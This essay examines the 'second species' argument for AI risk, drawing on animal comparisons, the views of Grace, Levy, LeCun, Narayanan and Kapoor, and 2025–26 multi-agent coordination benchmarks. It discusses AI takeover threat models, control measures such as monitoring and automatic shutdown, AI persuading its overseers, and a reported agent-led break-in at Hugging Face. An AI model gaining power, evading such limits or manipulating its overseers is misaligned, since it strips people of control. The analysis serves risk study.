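Premise 1.1, that people tend to get their way when they and other animals want the same land, holds up well. The exceptions, such as city rats and Argentine ants, are mostly small animals that breed fast or are hard to reach, and the word "tend" allows for them.

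The comparison most weakens premise 1.2, that people hold this position because they are more cognitively capable. If the premise rests on a general law that intelligence brings dominance, the law is false, since ants are dominant with little intelligence and great apes are intelligent but not dominant. If it concerns only humans, a weaker version holds, because intelligence was probably necessary for human power but also needed accumulated technique and large-scale cooperation. Grace and Young's wording, "cognitive and coordination abilities", fits this history better than the wiki's.

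According to premise 2, a newcomer that surpassed people in "these abilities" would take control, so it is ambiguous in the same way. If the abilities are those of an individual solving problems, the best evidence from other animals is that larger-brained mammals survive introduction to new places somewhat more often, and surviving is far from taking control. The premise is more plausible if the abilities include accumulating knowledge and cooperating. But a newcomer can displace the residents without being more intelligent. Argentine ants displaced other ants without having cleverer workers, and *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals without having clearly larger brains. Weakening premise 1.2 therefore removes one reason to expect people to lose control to AI, but it doesn't show that they will keep it.

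Biology can't settle premise 3, that AI will become the most cognitively able "species", because that depends on engineering. Large-brained animals tend to breed slowly, but the comparison suggests that AI won't face this obstacle, since a company can double the number of copies of an AI that it runs as soon as it has the chips and electricity. That supply limits the number of copies, but for now people control it.

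### Grace's Stone Age genius

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, rejects premise 1.2 by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power did come from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the people who lived between them, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Bob also benefits from better coordination, through banks, instant messaging and the internet, whereas Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

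Grace argues that intelligence makes only a modest difference even among people who share the same stock of knowledge. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike in ability for this to show what a much larger gap would do. The best and worst players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, and rough guesses put the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random at 400 to 2,800 points. The human range in chess is therefore wide, but this doesn't show that it is wide in the abilities that bring power. A reader of her post also objected that studies of income usually stop at an IQ of about 130 and probably miss most of the very rich.

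If Grace is right, a slightly superhuman AI should be compared with a whole society, not with one person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat cleverer than one person would not design better weapons than a whole society can, and Grace thinks people who expect it to are wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

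This argument holds for one AI or a few, but a million copies of an AI as capable as a good engineer would be a workforce ten times the size of the Manhattan Project's. Grace accepts that much depends on how much thinking AIs do in total and how much of it serves their own goals.

She also concedes that AI systems will probably easily outperform people at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. They would then be in a stronger position to compete than someone who attributed human dominance to individual intelligence would expect. Her objection therefore changes the reason for concern more than it reduces the concern. Her point about social position is still somewhat reassuring. A person's power depends on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and people may choose not to treat AIs that way.

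### Levy on intelligence without culture

The philosopher Neil Levy had made a similar case earlier. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) calls the usual view of human success the "Martian model", after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by reasoning. Levy contrasts this model with the fate of a British expedition whose two ships got stuck in the ice at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. The crews were well equipped, and the Netsilik Inuit regard the island as rich in resources, but everyone on the expedition died. About fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him how.

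Levy also cites an experiment in which adults showed chimpanzees and children how to drag sweets within reach using a rake with its tines down, which let many sweets slip through. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while the children tended to copy the adults. Levy takes this to mean that copying has served humans better than working things out, though a habit of copying helps only if most of the methods copied are good.

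Levy concludes that AIs relying on processing power alone, without cumulative culture, are unlikely to outcompete people intellectually. One objection is that culture mainly compensates for human weaknesses that engineers could leave out of an AI, such as slow thinking and a habit of looking for evidence that supports one's own view. Levy replies that faster processors don't remove the need for mental shortcuts, since even choosing a restaurant could involve an endless list of considerations. Bias can also be useful in a group. Two scientists who each defend their own theory and attack the other's may test both more thoroughly than two impartial ones would.

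The reassurance depends on AIs lacking culture, which isn't true of the AIs that companies have built since 2016. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They may still miss knowledge that nobody has written down. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner can use its builders' work without being able to explain it. But AIs could learn by working in factories, if people let them.

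Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AIs acquiring culture and improving it faster than people do. He also argues that they would then have a reason to keep people flourishing, because groups reason better when their members think differently. This argument is weaker than the rest, because an AI could get some variety from a few thousand people, or by training other AIs to disagree with it. Chickens also show that an animal can be useful to its keepers without living well. Levy concedes that AIs might simulate the diversity they need and that his case is not decisive.

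### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more knowledge and better tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to technology. Measured by power, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

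They count AI among the tools, so they think an AI should be compared with a person who also uses AI. They doubt that AI on its own would do much better in most work. As a test of their view, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters more for control, since an AI that was very good at it could gain power through the people who were supposed to restrain it.

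The distinction separates two steps that the second species argument treats as one. Greater capability may give AI systems more power, and greater power may lead to people losing control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make its goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend limiting its power through measures such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

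This fits human history well, because technique did far more than biology to change what people could do. It is less clear that AI is like earlier tools, which did not choose their own tasks. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls it deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs. A person using AI also has an advantage over AI alone only while the person adds something. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. If more work became like chess, people would contribute little beyond approving what the AI does.

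### Copying and pooling

One reply to all three arguments is that if shared knowledge and coordination made humans powerful, AI systems could have more of both. A medical school has to train each doctor separately, and the students don't learn everything their teachers know. A developer can train a model once and then run thousands of identical copies. It might also combine what different copies have learned by training a new version on records of their work, whereas people can pass on experience only through words and demonstrations.

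Henrich's model of cultural learning shows how much exact copying could matter. Its threshold for sustaining a skill is e^(a/b − 0.577) learners, where a is the loss in copying and b the variation between learners. If nothing is lost in copying, a = 0 and the threshold becomes

e^(−0.577) ≈ 0.56

which is less than one, so no group is too small to keep the skill. The catch is that perfect copies do not vary either. With b also at zero, the skill lasts forever and never improves. AI developers would need to produce variation deliberately, for example by letting copies try different methods, and then copy the best result. People do much the same, but with losses at every step.

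Copies of one model may also share its mistakes, which gives Levy's point about diversity some force. A thousand copies give little better advice than one if they all overlook the same thing.

Even if the reply is right, it matters whether AI's advantage comes from sharing or from the brilliance of single systems. People can restrict which copies communicate, limit what they remember and set the rules under which they work together. Controlling the thoughts inside one mind would be harder. Others think this makes little difference, because a group of AIs collectively far more capable than people would be about as hard to oversee as one brilliant machine. They are probably right about a group that has communicated freely for a long time, but people have more places to intervene before then.

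### How well AI agents work together

Tests give little sign that groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, coordinate automatically. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes a 2025 study of seven systems that divide work between agents. Across more than 200 tasks, the systems often did little better than a single agent. About 42% of failures came from how the task or roles were specified, and about 37% from agents working at cross purposes.

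*Silo-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of coordination with teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 tasks. It compared each team with a single agent:

cost of coordination = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

If one agent solves 80% of the tasks and a team solves 40%, the team has lost half the single agent's ability. Every model did worse as its teams grew. The agents collected the information they needed but failed to combine it, and they communicated more sparsely in large teams, where they needed communication most.

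Disagreement over goals does not explain all of these failures. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups in which helping cost the agents nothing, and still found large losses in efficiency when the group doubled in size:

| Model | Efficiency with 10 agents | Efficiency with 20 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 95% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95% | 30% |
| o3 | 45% | 18% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini, yet groups of o3 agents were much less efficient. The fall in efficiency looks smaller when measured by total output. Groups of o3-mini produced about 103 units with 10 agents and 187 with 20, so output per agent dropped by only 9%.

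Larger groups of agents also spend more effort on communicating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared 260 arrangements of agents, found that the number of exchanges grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.72. Doubling a large group would then multiply total exchanges by about 3.3 and exchanges per agent by about 1.65.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) gave teams longer projects that required them to gather resources, work through a chain of technologies, meet at one site and build together. Teams of language models scored about 6% of the possible total at each of the easy, medium and hard levels. On construction, the best language model earned 7% of the available reward, and no other earned more than 2%. Among models that anyone can download and run, bigger ones did not reliably coordinate better.

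These results count against Grace's guess that AI will be superhumanly good at coordinating, at least for agents so far. They also fit the biological evidence that individual and collective ability differ, as the ants and people in the maze showed. But the tasks were artificial, and the teams in the construction test had no practice together. A company of untrained strangers would not do well either. The comparison in *Silo-Bench* also favors the single agent, which did not have to exchange information. An AI that can keep a whole problem in view may need fewer collaborators than a person does.

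Poor average scores do not show that large groups of agents are harmless, since the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked together on the break-in at Hugging Face the month before. Following groups of agents for months would give better evidence on the cultural question, because it would show whether their techniques keep improving as copies are replaced or get worse each time.

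### Power and motive

An AI that could take control might not try to. LeCun and Zador's evolutionary argument was about where the wish to dominate comes from, and LeCun has since made the broader claim that intelligence and dominance are independent. He points out that the cleverest people do not rule the rest, and that political leaders often employ staff who are cleverer than they are and do not want to take their place. He expects engineers to build AI to be like those staff.

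Among animals, the wish for rank does not rise steadily with intelligence, which supports LeCun on that point. But an AI with conflicting goals could displace people without any such wish, as builders displaced the Xerces blue butterfly. His comparison of AI to staff also leaves out what stops human staff from taking power, including laws, rivals and the limits of what one person can do. Some dictators began as trusted officials. LeCun assumes that engineers will know how to build an AI that stays loyal without those checks, which his opponents doubt.

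Grace offers a better reason to expect restraint. She would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would in principle help, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea is laughable. The same is true of nearly every human goal. Likewise, overpowering humanity might never be the best way for an AI to raise a shop's sales.

Her argument depends on how hard it would be to take control, and taking control becomes easier as an agent gains power. Farmers did not clear forests until they had tools that made it worthwhile. If intelligence and coordination made a takeover easy for an AI, a previously harmless goal could become dangerous without changing. Motive and power are therefore not fully independent, even if LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate.

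### Where the analogy fails

The ancestors of gorillas had no control over how humans evolved, but people design AI systems, test them before release and can go back to an earlier version. That is a large advantage, though a smaller one if developers cannot tell which goals their training has produced. Developers may also lack two advantages that cattle breeders had, which were many generations to correct mistakes and animals that could not affect how breeders chose the next ones.

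People also own AI systems and sell the work those systems do. Grace points out that a person gains power partly by earning wages, whereas an AI's earnings would normally go to its owner. An AI might write advertisements for years without acquiring money, votes or legal rights. It would also have little reason to build up private technology when it could sell its ideas into the shared stock, as human households do. Ownership creates a different problem that a comparison between species misses. The owners of capable AI could gain power over other people even if every system did as its owner asked, and competing owners have reasons to give their systems more money, access and freedom to act.

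AI also depends on people, who run the factories that make its chips and maintain the power stations that supply its electricity. An AI that eliminated humans under these conditions would soon stop working. In this respect AI is more like cattle than an invading ant. Unlike cattle, though, an AI might eventually control enough machines to maintain itself. People can also come to depend on AI. Once hospitals and banks rely on it, switching it off becomes difficult, even for people who no longer trust it.

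Corporations may be a closer comparison to AI than animals are. People create, own and trade corporations, which have abilities far beyond any individual's and pursue goals that differ from most people's. Grace rewrites the basic argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI", and the rewritten argument seems to imply that corporations will take control of the future. Corporations do cause harm, but people have mostly kept them in check, partly because their staff are humans who can refuse an order, report a crime or resign. A corporation that replaced its staff with copies of an AI would lose that check unless someone had built a substitute.
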